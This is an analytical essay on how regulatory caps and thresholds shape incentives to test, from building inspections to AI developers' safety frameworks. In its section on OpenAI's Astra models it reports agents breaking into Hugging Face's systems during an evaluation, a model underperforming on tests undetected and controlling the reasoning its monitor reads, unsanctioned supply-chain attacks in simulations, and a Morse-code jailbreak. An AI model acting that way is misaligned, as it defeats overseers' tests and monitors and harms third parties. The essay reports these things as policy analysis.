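The expected charges cover the subsidies, assuming that 65% of assets are below the limit, with an average failure probability of 4%, and that owners repair the other 35%. Expected charges are then 0.65 × 0.04 × 4.02 and subsidies are 0.35 × 0.30, both about 0.105 per asset.

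Each scheme makes the legal limit redundant and the owner's cost curve concave again, so no owner would pay to avoid an inspection. Under the mix, however, the owner gets only 70% of the benefit of an inspection and will turn down some that are worth their price to society. Pozzi and colleagues therefore add a payment for inspecting, equal to 30% of the inspection's value to society. For the sensor in their example, the payment at the limit is about 0.10 of the cost of a repair.

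A large charge on failure deters only owners who can pay it. The regulator could instead collect the charge in advance, in proportion to the current probability of failure. An owner who left an asset at the 10% limit would then pay 0.1 × 4.02, or about 0.40. Pozzi and colleagues put this payment at about four repairs, but that appears to be the charge for an actual failure. As with any linear penalty, the average charge doesn't depend on whether the owner inspects.

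Under these schemes, the regulator must know society's cost of failure to choose the limit, the owner's private cost to set the charge, and the distribution of risk across all assets to balance the budget. To set the inspection payment, it must also know what each kind of inspection would be worth at each level of risk.

Mistakes in setting the price matter because a price doesn't guarantee that the probability of failure stays under the cap. If insurance reduces the owner's loss from a failure to 1, the mix leads the owner to repair only when that probability is above 0.70/5.02, or about 14%. The regulator could keep the 10% limit as a backstop. The owner's costs would then jump again at the limit, but only by 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the same owner under the limit alone, so even a badly set price would remove most of the incentive to avoid tests.

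The calculations get much harder when several owners depend on one another. Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, study systems such as road networks, where each owner maintains one component and everyone suffers if the whole system fails. Everyone sees the inspection results. Even without a legal limit, an owner may resist an inspection because the others' reactions could leave that owner with the repair bill. Balcan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest subsidy that prevents this is computationally hard in general. They also showed that a regulator can learn a good subsidy from a manageable number of similar cases, such as earlier projects in neighbouring counties.

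### Compulsory inspection

A regulator can also make owners inspect. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that it could prescribe a formula for an inspection's value to society, then require owners to buy any inspection that costs less than that value. They expect this to be controversial. The regulator would no longer need to know the owner's private losses, but it would still need to know how reliable and expensive each inspection is.

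SEAOC, an association of structural engineers in California, opposes proposals to require inspections every 10 to 15 years. It argues that the performance of buildings in the state doesn't justify them, that there is no evidence they would prevent damage or collapse, and that they could distract from more useful work. It would prefer better enforcement of existing maintenance rules. If SEAOC is right, these inspections would have little value even to society.

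New Zealand lets owners decline to have a building assessed but discourages it. If a council tells an owner that a building may be earthquake-prone, the owner has 12 months to supply an engineering assessment, according to *Owners of potentially earthquake-prone buildings*, a guide from the country's building ministry, MBIE. If the owner declines, the council must classify the building as earthquake-prone with the lowest rating. It may also commission an assessment itself and charge the owner for it.

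A rule like this would make declining the test as expensive as failing it. For the owner at 9%, declining would cost 1 and taking the test would have an expected cost of 0.605, so the owner would take it. But the rule would also make overvaluation more common, because every owner would then have the incentives of someone over the limit and might pay up to nearly 0.4 for a test that is worth 0.05 to society.

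By April 2018, Auckland's council had identified 1,800 buildings as earthquake-prone and was letting owners either accept the rating or get a second opinion. RNZ's *Auckland building owners seek second opinions on quake checks* (2018) reports that more than 150 had chosen to spend thousands of dollars to have the rating reconsidered. In the model, owners who fail to meet a limit should behave this way, but this isn't evidence that they overpaid. Some of the original ratings may have been wrong, and correcting those would benefit society too.

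### What an owner can be blamed for

Liability law can discourage inspection even where no numerical limit applies. Pozzi and colleagues point to the distinction between negligence (failing to take the care expected of a prudent person) and recklessness (knowingly exposing others to a risk). The law usually treats recklessness as worse, so an owner who does nothing about a worrying report may face a heavier penalty than one who never commissioned a report.

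This makes the owner's costs jump again when the owner goes from suspecting a problem to knowing about it. The owner can avoid the jump by repairing after a bad inspection result, but an owner who doesn't expect to repair has a reason not to inspect. Courts could reduce this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, much as New Zealand gives the lowest rating to an owner who declines an assessment.

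Pozzi and colleagues mention an environmental clean-up that the social scientist Steve Rayner described. A computer model predicted that the project was on course, and its managers limited field sampling to reduce the chance that a sample would contradict the model.

### Do owners really avoid inspections?

The figures of −0.14 and 0.56 come from a model with invented costs and an owner who calculates perfectly. In their 2020 paper, Pozzi and colleagues did not survey owners, examine inspection records, or estimate how often anyone avoids an inspection for this reason. Evidence from practice shows that the incentive exists, but the evidence on how many people act on it is much weaker.

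New Zealand's review of its rules, MBIE's *Earthquake-prone building system and seismic risk management review* (2025), shows how large the jump can be. Repair is compulsory for buildings rated below 34% of the standard for new ones. This limit applies to assessed strength rather than probability, but an assessment can likewise push a building across it. The owner of a shop in Dannevirke had bought the building for NZ$50,000 and estimated that strengthening it would cost NZ$200,000. Tenants sometimes leave after a low rating, even though the law doesn't require them to.

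Owners can also bring a building into the system by commissioning an assessment for their own purposes. Councils may classify a building as earthquake-prone at any time if they receive information that suggests it is, and some have done so after assessments for the property market revealed defects. This gives owners who suspect a problem a reason not to commission an assessment. But owners can charge higher rents for buildings with high ratings, which is a reason to get one if they expect a good result.

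The review found that many owners wait until the deadline to act, but it attributed much of the difficulty to money, insurance, heritage rules and disputes between apartment owners. These problems would delay repairs even if nobody minded being inspected. The review did not measure how many owners avoided assessments.

It did recommend a change that would weaken the incentive not to inspect. Duties would be imposed on high-risk types of concrete and brick building instead of relying on individual strength assessments. An owner can't avoid learning that a building is made of unreinforced brick. But a rule based on type ignores differences between buildings of the same type, including those an assessment would have revealed. According to MBIE's *How the earthquake-prone building system works*, Auckland no longer has any buildings classified as earthquake-prone, and a new system will replace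 the current one in the rest of the country on 1 July 2027.

More direct evidence of refusal comes from wildlife protection. In *Conservation Behavior of Private Landowners*, Brook studied how American landowners responded when the government listed the Preble's meadow jumping mouse as a threatened species. In interviews, the responses included refusing to allow a survey for the mouse. But landowners' decisions also depended on factors other than cost, including resentment of regulation, peer pressure, attitudes to the federal government and a wish to preserve a farming way of life. Some landowners might have refused a survey even if its result could not have cost them anything.

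## 2023 to 2026: thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks and in law

Starting in 2023, the leading AI developers published safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Governments have since written parts of this practice into law. Unlike a bridge owner, a developer largely sets the limit that its tests might show it has crossed.

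Almost none of these rules caps a probability, so how far the problems of caps carry over depends on what each rule limits instead.

### What the frameworks limit

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

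Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, is organised differently, with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and recurring Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic's judgement of the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, therefore matters most.

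Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, tests first show whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI then has to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must do this before deploying a High model, and for a Critical model it must also do it during development, even if it never plans to release the model. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found this structure more sensible than the earlier one but objected that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

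The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has a similar structure. Its thresholds are called "critical capability levels", and DeepMind sets alert thresholds on its tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Once a model reaches a critical level, DeepMind must approve a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before making the model generally available.

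Some tests used under these frameworks have numerical thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a biology test in which the model predicts which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly. OpenAI's provisional threshold for Critical is a score of 0.600, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528. OpenAI set the thresholds for three newer tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. The thresholds apply to test scores, and nobody has worked out what probability of harm corresponds to a score of 0.600.

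### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce the large-scale dangers it calls systemic risks. Developers can choose to show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. Those who sign the code must define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin. The code comes closest to a probability cap, but the estimate can be a probability, a score or a verbal rating, and the developer decides what is acceptable.

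California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for one.

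New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

| Rule | What it limits | When it applies | What prompts a new assessment | Is testing compulsory? |
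|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Residual risk, as Anthropic judges it | In recurring reports | The reporting schedule, or a much more capable model | Only under its own policy |
| OpenAI's framework | Capability level, then judged residual risk | At each major release; during development too if Critical | A new frontier model, or a change that makes earlier reports out of date | Only under its own policy |
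| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability level, then judged residual risk | At general release, and for some abilities at large internal deployments | Regular tests with alert thresholds | Only under its own policy |
| EU code | Capability tiers, then judged acceptability | To each model throughout its life | Trigger points the developer sets, or reason to doubt an earlier assessment | Yes, through the AI Act |
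| California's SB 53 | Nothing directly; developers must follow their own frameworks | To each new model, with a yearly review of the framework | A new or substantially modified model | As far as the framework promises it |
| New York's and Illinois's acts | As in California | From January 2027 | Much as in California | As in California, with audits in Illinois from 2028 |

A law that makes developers keep the promises in a particular document gives them a reason to be careful about what they promise there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California law and as a public summary under the EU code. When publishing it in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements. The two documents overlap, but California will find it harder to enforce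 a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

### How far the comparison with a cap goes

The frameworks resemble an updated cap in that a developer judges each major model on the latest evidence about that model, and none of these rules keeps a running total of risk. OpenAI did not have to subtract the risk from GPT-6 Astra when it decided whether the risk from GPT-6.2 Astra was acceptable. A developer gets a fresh allowance with each release, like the drone that reapplies its 5% cap after each stretch.

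A probability also hides in the phrase developers use when tests are inconclusive, which is that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Read literally, the phrase stands for a rule such as

P(model has the capability | evidence) ≤ ε

where ε is small but nobody has said how small. If the probability rises above ε, extra duties apply. A test can therefore trigger those duties, as an inspection can for a building.

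The comparison fails in other respects. Crossing a capability threshold usually makes a release slower and more expensive but doesn't prohibit it, so bad news rarely leaves a developer with no permissible plan. Because "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, outsiders can't check whether the standard stays the same from one release to the next. A developer could accept twice as much risk this year as last year under the same wording, whereas a planner who reverses a plan under a numerical cap leaves evidence of the reversal.

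### Proposals for a number

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed explicit limits on risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds because they concern what people care about. But they thought estimates of such probabilities were too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They recommended using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

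This arrangement would remove some of the instability of an updated cap, because a new estimate of the probability of harm would not by itself change what a developer must do. The instability returns whenever someone recalculates the capability thresholds. A limit on how much each system may increase the risk does not limit the total risk, because every new system can add its own permitted share.

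The physicist Max Tegmark has urged companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a highly advanced system. The precedent is the Manhattan Project, which Arthur Compton recalled had accepted a chance of slightly less than three in a million that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That limit applied to a single test. AI developers make a long series of decisions and learn from each one, so they would also have to say whether such a number applies to one model or to all of them.

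### Why companies changed their commitments

Companies have revised these frameworks repeatedly. A revision is time-inconsistent only if the company could foresee the need for it. A company that revises a rule after discovering that it measured the wrong thing is correcting a mistake. Revisions made under commercial pressure are harder to classify, because a company can often foresee that pressure.

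OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these scores with a requirement to sufficiently minimise risk. It also dropped persuasion as a category, saying that it did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing, and pointed out that the earlier Critical threshold had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Even so, moving a risk to a different policy looks more like revising a rule than evading it, and OpenAI had no obvious need to evade this one at the time.

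The 2025 revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them under this clause would not be time-inconsistent, since the plan provides for it. But the clause lets OpenAI weaken the framework when competition is most intense, which is probably when outsiders would most want it to hold.

The timing of one of Anthropic's changes counts against it. Version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders trying to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The original requirement may have been too broad, but Anthropic had long known it would have to meet the standard and did not relax it until shortly before the release.

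The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

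Anthropic learned something new about the rule when it found that a test can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Slow action by governments was also new information, if Anthropic had expected them to act sooner. But Anthropic could already foresee in 2023 that rivals would be close behind it, and a promise to pause matters mainly when rivals will not pause too. To the extent that competition explains the change, this revision comes closer than the others to the foreseeable kind of reversal.

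Some later revisions added constraints. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The Critical rating for Astra

The Astra models were the first test of Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

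OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach High, the level below Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

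During a hacking evaluation, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after that incident. It also says that expanded monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August. The rating and the break-in came so close together that it is impossible to say exactly how much of this delay the threshold caused.

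OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model was Critical. The company's experts had given Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version that lacked some of the normal protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

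The outside evidence was less clear. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved a challenge of the hardest grade, "Elite". A company that wanted to choose the lower rating could have cited these results.

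The framework then required OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards both to continue development and to release the model. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users.

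OpenAI published much of the evidence for this decision, including some that was unfavourable. The four private firms it hired found no bypass of the safeguards that met its criteria for a serious failure, while OpenAI found some itself and fixed them. But the monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model and may intervene only after harm has occurred. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitor reads. When testers told it to underperform on evaluations, it could do so undetected. The framework sets no maximum probability of harm, so a reader can't tell from this evidence whether the decision was close.

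GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and rated the model Critical at launch. AISI published its results on 1 December.

The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building, with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The network had no active defenders, and a setup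 error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI considers the results consistent with a Critical rating for both models.

GPT-6 Astra was therefore rated, then released, and the result was published afterwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but the public learned of the test two weeks after the release. The published result created no new duty under the framework, because OpenAI has no level above Critical. AISI had also tested the model with its safeguards off, whereas the decision to release depended on the risk with them on. The result does make that decision more consequential, because anyone who gets past the safeguards gains a tool that can break into a fairly secure network for a few hundred dollars. Whether to reconsider is again up to OpenAI.

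On 18 August, between the first warning and the final rating, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it described added to its obligations, with more monitoring and stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, and it kept its existing definition of Critical. This looks more like learning from the break-in than like time inconsistency, although a time-inconsistent planner would also rewrite a rule just as it began to bind.

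### Do thresholds discourage testing?

There is little direct evidence that developers test less, later or more narrowly because a result could delay a product or create legal liability.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. The same spring, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report. Both cases concern speed, and a developer in a hurry would cut testing time even if no test result could restrict what it did. People familiar with OpenAI's testing blamed competition for the cut. Google's late report doesn't show that its tests were late.

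Results from outside testers show that a developer's own tests can be too narrow. Before release, OpenAI found that Astra was much better than its predecessor at respecting security restrictions and staying within its authorised tasks. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had missed or underweighted an important kind of behaviour in its tests, but this doesn't show that it avoided looking, since it may not have thought to test for such attacks.

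The Astra rating is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI looked for the capability with long and expensive tests, adopted the stricter rating despite some mixed results, and announced it. It had also replaced older hacking tests that its models had mastered. In biology, it retired two tests for Critical capability, but Astra had scored 0% on one, where the threshold was 30%, and about 11% on the other, where the threshold was 90%, so retiring them did not help Astra avoid a higher rating.

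This is one case, though, and the rating delayed OpenAI by weeks at most. A "Critical" rating may even help advertise a model sold to security professionals. A rating that stopped a release altogether would be a much harder test of a developer's willingness to evaluate its models.

Treating an uncertain result as a positive one changes these incentives. Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without establishing that the model needed them, and OpenAI has planned for High cyber capability in the same way. A developer that has already put the safeguards in place has no reason to avoid a test that might confirm the need for them. Like the owner of a building already over the limit, it may still want a test that could show they are unnecessary. But if it intends to keep the safeguards anyway, it has little reason to find out exactly how capable the model is.

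There is even less evidence about liability. SB 53 is less than a year old, and it may affect incentives mainly when a developer writes its framework, before any test is run. A developer that must keep the promises in its framework can reduce its liability by promising fewer or vaguer tests, without refusing to run any. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. The timing is consistent with an attempt to reduce liability, but the reasons Anthropic gave could also explain the removal.

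## A staged AI release worked through under each rule

Current AI frameworks and laws don't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a worked example has to use invented numbers. Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer can release it to everyone, to a limited group of customers, or to no one. A model that isn't dangerous carries no risk, and the cap on the chance of catastrophe is 1%.

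| Choice | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe if the model is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe before any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Limited release | 40 | 2% | 0.2% |
| No release | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a test, full release satisfies the cap and the developer gets 100.

### What a free test is worth

Now suppose a free test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. Under an updated cap, the developer could not release a dangerous model at all, since even limited release would have a 2% risk. The expected benefit with the test is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the test is worth −10, and a developer who is allowed to skip it will do so.

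Under a whole-plan cap, the developer can release the model in full whatever the test shows, because the plan's total risk is still 0.8%. The test is worth 0. But one time in ten, the developer gives everyone a model it knows to be dangerous, with a risk eight times the cap.

If the developer instead counts a catastrophe as a loss of 3,000, full release without a test is worth 100 − 0.008 × 3,000 = 76, and limited release is worth 34. After a bad result, full release is worth −140 and limited release −20, so the developer withholds the model. The expected value with the test is 90, so the test is worth 14, and it reduces the risk of catastrophe from 0.8% to zero.

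As with the two retailers, the updated cap and the price lead to the same decisions, but under the price the value of the test also includes the harm prevented, which adds 24. Any price between 2,000 and 10,000 would lead to the same decisions, although the value of the test rises with the price from 6 to 70.

Real tests make mistakes. Take one that catches 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. Alarms come for 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of models, and

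P(dangerous | alarm) = 0.06/0.105 ≈ 57%

P(dangerous | no alarm) = 0.04/0.895 ≈ 4.5%

After an alarm, even limited release has a 1.14% risk, so the updated cap forbids it. The price allows it because 40 − 0.0114 × 3,000 is positive, at about 6.

| Test and rule | Decision | Expected benefit | Overall chance of catastrophe | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, any of the rules | Full release | 100 | 0.8% | n/a |
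| Perfect, updated cap | Full release if safe, none if dangerous | 90 | 0% | −10 |
| Perfect, whole-plan cap | Full release either way | 100 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Perfect, price of 3,000 | Full release if safe, none if dangerous | 90 | 0% | +14 |
| Imperfect, updated cap | Full release if no alarm, none after an alarm | 89.5 | 0.32% | −10.5 |
| Imperfect, whole-plan cap | Full release either way | 100 | 0.8% | 0 |
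| Imperfect, price of 3,000 | Full release if no alarm, limited after an alarm | 93.7 | 0.44% | +4.5 |

### A model that can't pass untested

In this variant, the risks from a dangerous model rise to 20% for full release and 5% for limited release. Without a test, full release now has an overall risk of 2%, which breaks the cap. Limited release has an overall risk of 0.5%, so the developer chooses it and gets 40.

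Under a whole-plan cap of 1%, a developer with a perfect test releases the model in full if it is safe. The model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, so if the test shows danger, the cap allows a risk of up to 1%/0.1 = 10%. The best non-randomised plan therefore gives a dangerous model a limited release, at a 5% risk, which is five times the cap. This plan has an expected benefit of 94.

A developer who gets the bad result and applies the 1% cap again will cancel that limited release. The expected benefit is then 90, the same as if the developer had used an updated cap from the start. Most people would approve of the cancellation. It mainly harms anyone who relied on the plan, such as a customer who had been promised access whatever the result.

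Under an updated cap, the same developer now wants to test. A perfect test raises the benefit from 40 to 90, so it is worth 50. The imperfect test is worth almost as much, 49.5, because a model that raises no alarm has a full-release risk of 0.89%, just inside the cap. With a price on risk of 3,000 instead of a cap, the imperfect test is worth 25.5, because this rule also subtracts the risk from dangerous models that the test misses.

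The cap can also make a nearly useless test valuable. If the chance that the model is dangerous were 5.1%, full release would have a risk of 1.02%, just over the cap. A test that moved that chance to 4.9% or 5.3%, with equal probability, would give the developer an even chance of a full release and so be worth 30. If the rule instead put a price of 3,000 on the harm, the test would be worth nothing, because the developer would release the model in full after either result. In the model of Pozzi and colleagues, owners just over a legal limit overpay for information in the same way.

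The price also has a weakness in this version, because it favors releasing an untested model to everyone at twice the probability the cap allows. Without a test, full release is worth 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 40 and limited release is worth 25. The price would have to exceed 4,000 to prevent full release without a test.

### Twenty releases

A cap on each release does not limit the total. If a developer makes twenty releases, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

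1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

If the risks of the twenty releases are independent, keeping the total to 1% would require a risk of about 0.05% per release. If all twenty relied on the same safeguard, so that either all or none of them would fail, the total could be as low as 1% even with a 1% risk per release.

A developer can also split one release into stages. Releasing the riskier model fully at once carries a 2% risk, which exceeds the cap, but two stages that add about one percentage point each could satisfy it. Staged release is normally a precaution because evidence can arrive between stages. If none arrives, a cap on each stage lets the developer take the same total risk that the cap forbids in a single release.

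Philosophers know this problem from a case in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006), which argues against the view that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. Shooting a deliberate attacker is right, but killing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden, and nobody knows whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose the rule permits a shot if the chance that the target is innocent is below 10%. For each skier the chance is 9%, so each shot is permissible on its own. But shooting both carries a 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17% chance of killing someone innocent, which the rule forbids.

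*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) offers one reply, that the rule should rest on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces a 9% risk of being wrongly killed, and shooting one doesn't increase the other's risk. This reply helps much less with AI releases, because the same people may be exposed to every one of them. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk over twenty releases is the full 18.2%.

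Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises that difficulty and a worse one. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated. A soldier would then be allowed to end a war by destroying one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people, but not by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. Likewise, a release certain to kill a million randomly chosen people out of eight billion would pass a 1% cap on individual risk, because each person's risk would be only 0.0125%.

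In *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, Kirkpatrick (2017) responds to a related argument about exposing people to negligible risks for small benefits. Kirkpatrick argues that "each of these risks is permissible" does not imply "it is permissible to run them all". This seems the natural answer for a regulator, who can set one limit for a single release and another for a series of releases.

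Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, prefers to judge each choice separately and set no threshold for combinations. By that standard, all twenty releases are permissible if each one is. Tarsney admits the awkward consequence that someone may kill both skiers with one bullet if they are also able to shoot them separately, but not if their only options are to shoot both or neither. Similarly, a developer would be allowed to release two models together only if it was also able to release them one at a time.

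The trouble is not specific to one threshold. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that no rule can forbid acts purely for their own riskiness, allow some risks, and always give the same verdict on acts taken singly and together. Lee-Stronach's alternatives compare the available options. One minimises wrongdoing first and considers benefits only to break ties. In the release example, not releasing is always safer, so this rule would forbid every untested release, and a perfect test would be worth 90. But it would also forbid release after any test that left any doubt. Another alternative limits how much benefits can count against a wrong. It works like a penalty on risk, set so that no benefit could outweigh a certain catastrophe but benefits could still outweigh a small chance of one.

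### Five responses

A regulator or developer that wants to keep a cap can add something to it. None of the usual additions deals with every failure.

| Response | What it removes | What it leaves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before the decision | Refusal to test | Weak tests; risk that builds up over a series | Minimum standards for tests |
| A published plan for each possible result | Reversals that nobody notices | Refusal to test; risk that builds up | Results defined beforehand and a penalty for departing from the plan |
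| A running risk budget | Unlimited total risk | Some refusal to test | Numerical estimates and a rule on whose releases count |
| A price on risk behind a cap | Most refusal and overvaluation | Distortion close to the cap; risk that builds up | A price, and payment before release |
| An outside party that decides on testing | Refusal and wasteful testing | Reversals; risk that builds up | Access to models, expertise and independence |

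Compulsory testing stops a developer from skipping the test but gives it no reason to want a good one. In the first version of the example, a test that catches only one dangerous model in ten and never raises a false alarm would reduce the developer's expected benefit by 1 under the updated cap, compared with 10 for the perfect test. It would lower the risk only from 0.8% to 0.72%. A developer that can choose the test will choose the weak one. If risk is instead priced at 3,000, the developer will prefer the perfect test, which is worth 14, compared with 1.4 for the weak one.

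*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that commercial developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible. Minimum standards would help, but they can cover only known weaknesses. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. It mentioned a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release.

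Publishing a plan for each test result makes reversals visible. Before testing the riskier model, the developer would have to write either "if it is dangerous, we will release it to a limited group at a 5% risk" or "if it is dangerous, we will not release it". Customers and regulators could object to the first plan while there was still time to change it. Afterwards, they could compare the developer's actions with the plan. But the plan would need an exception for unforeseen results, and a broad one would let the developer depart from the plan whenever it liked. Publication would not make the developer more willing to test, and under an updated cap the plan would show exactly what the developer stood to lose from a bad result.

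A running budget limits total risk and also changes the incentive to test. Suppose a developer has twenty models like the one in the first version. It keeps the 1% cap on each release and adds a 4% limit on the sum of the risks it runs. Without tests, its best option is twenty limited releases at 0.2% each, for a benefit of 800. If it gives every model a perfect test, it runs no risk and expects a benefit of 1,800. With only the cap on each release, testing every model would have lowered its expected benefit by 200.

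The incentive to skip tests does not disappear, however. The developer does best to test fifteen models and release the other five untested, at 0.8% each, for

15 × 90 + 5 × 100 = 1,850

This uses the whole budget. The total risk is about 4%, compared with 14.8% if the developer releases all twenty in full without testing. A smaller budget would allow fewer untested releases, and only a budget below 0.8% would rule out fully releasing any untested model.

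The budget also needs a rule about whose releases count. Huemer asks the same question about juries. If a limit on the risk of convicting innocent people covered every trial in the country, each conviction would make the next one harder. If it covered only a juror's own cases, the standard of proof would depend on how often that juror had served. A budget for each AI company would give every new company a fresh allowance, while a budget for the whole industry would let one developer use up another's. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". This is less strange in regulation, where a factory that has used its pollution allowance has to stop polluting even if its next tonne would do no more harm than its first.

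With a price of 3,000 added to an updated cap of 1%, the perfect test is still worth 14. The imperfect test is worth 3.9 instead of 4.5, because the cap forbids limited release after an alarm. The developer can still lose from a weak test close to the cap. If the chance of danger is 12.4% and a test moves it to 12.2% or 12.6%, the developer loses 30 under the cap alone and about 19 under the cap and price together. A price of 8,000 would remove this loss, because the developer would then switch from full to limited release at the same point with or without the cap.

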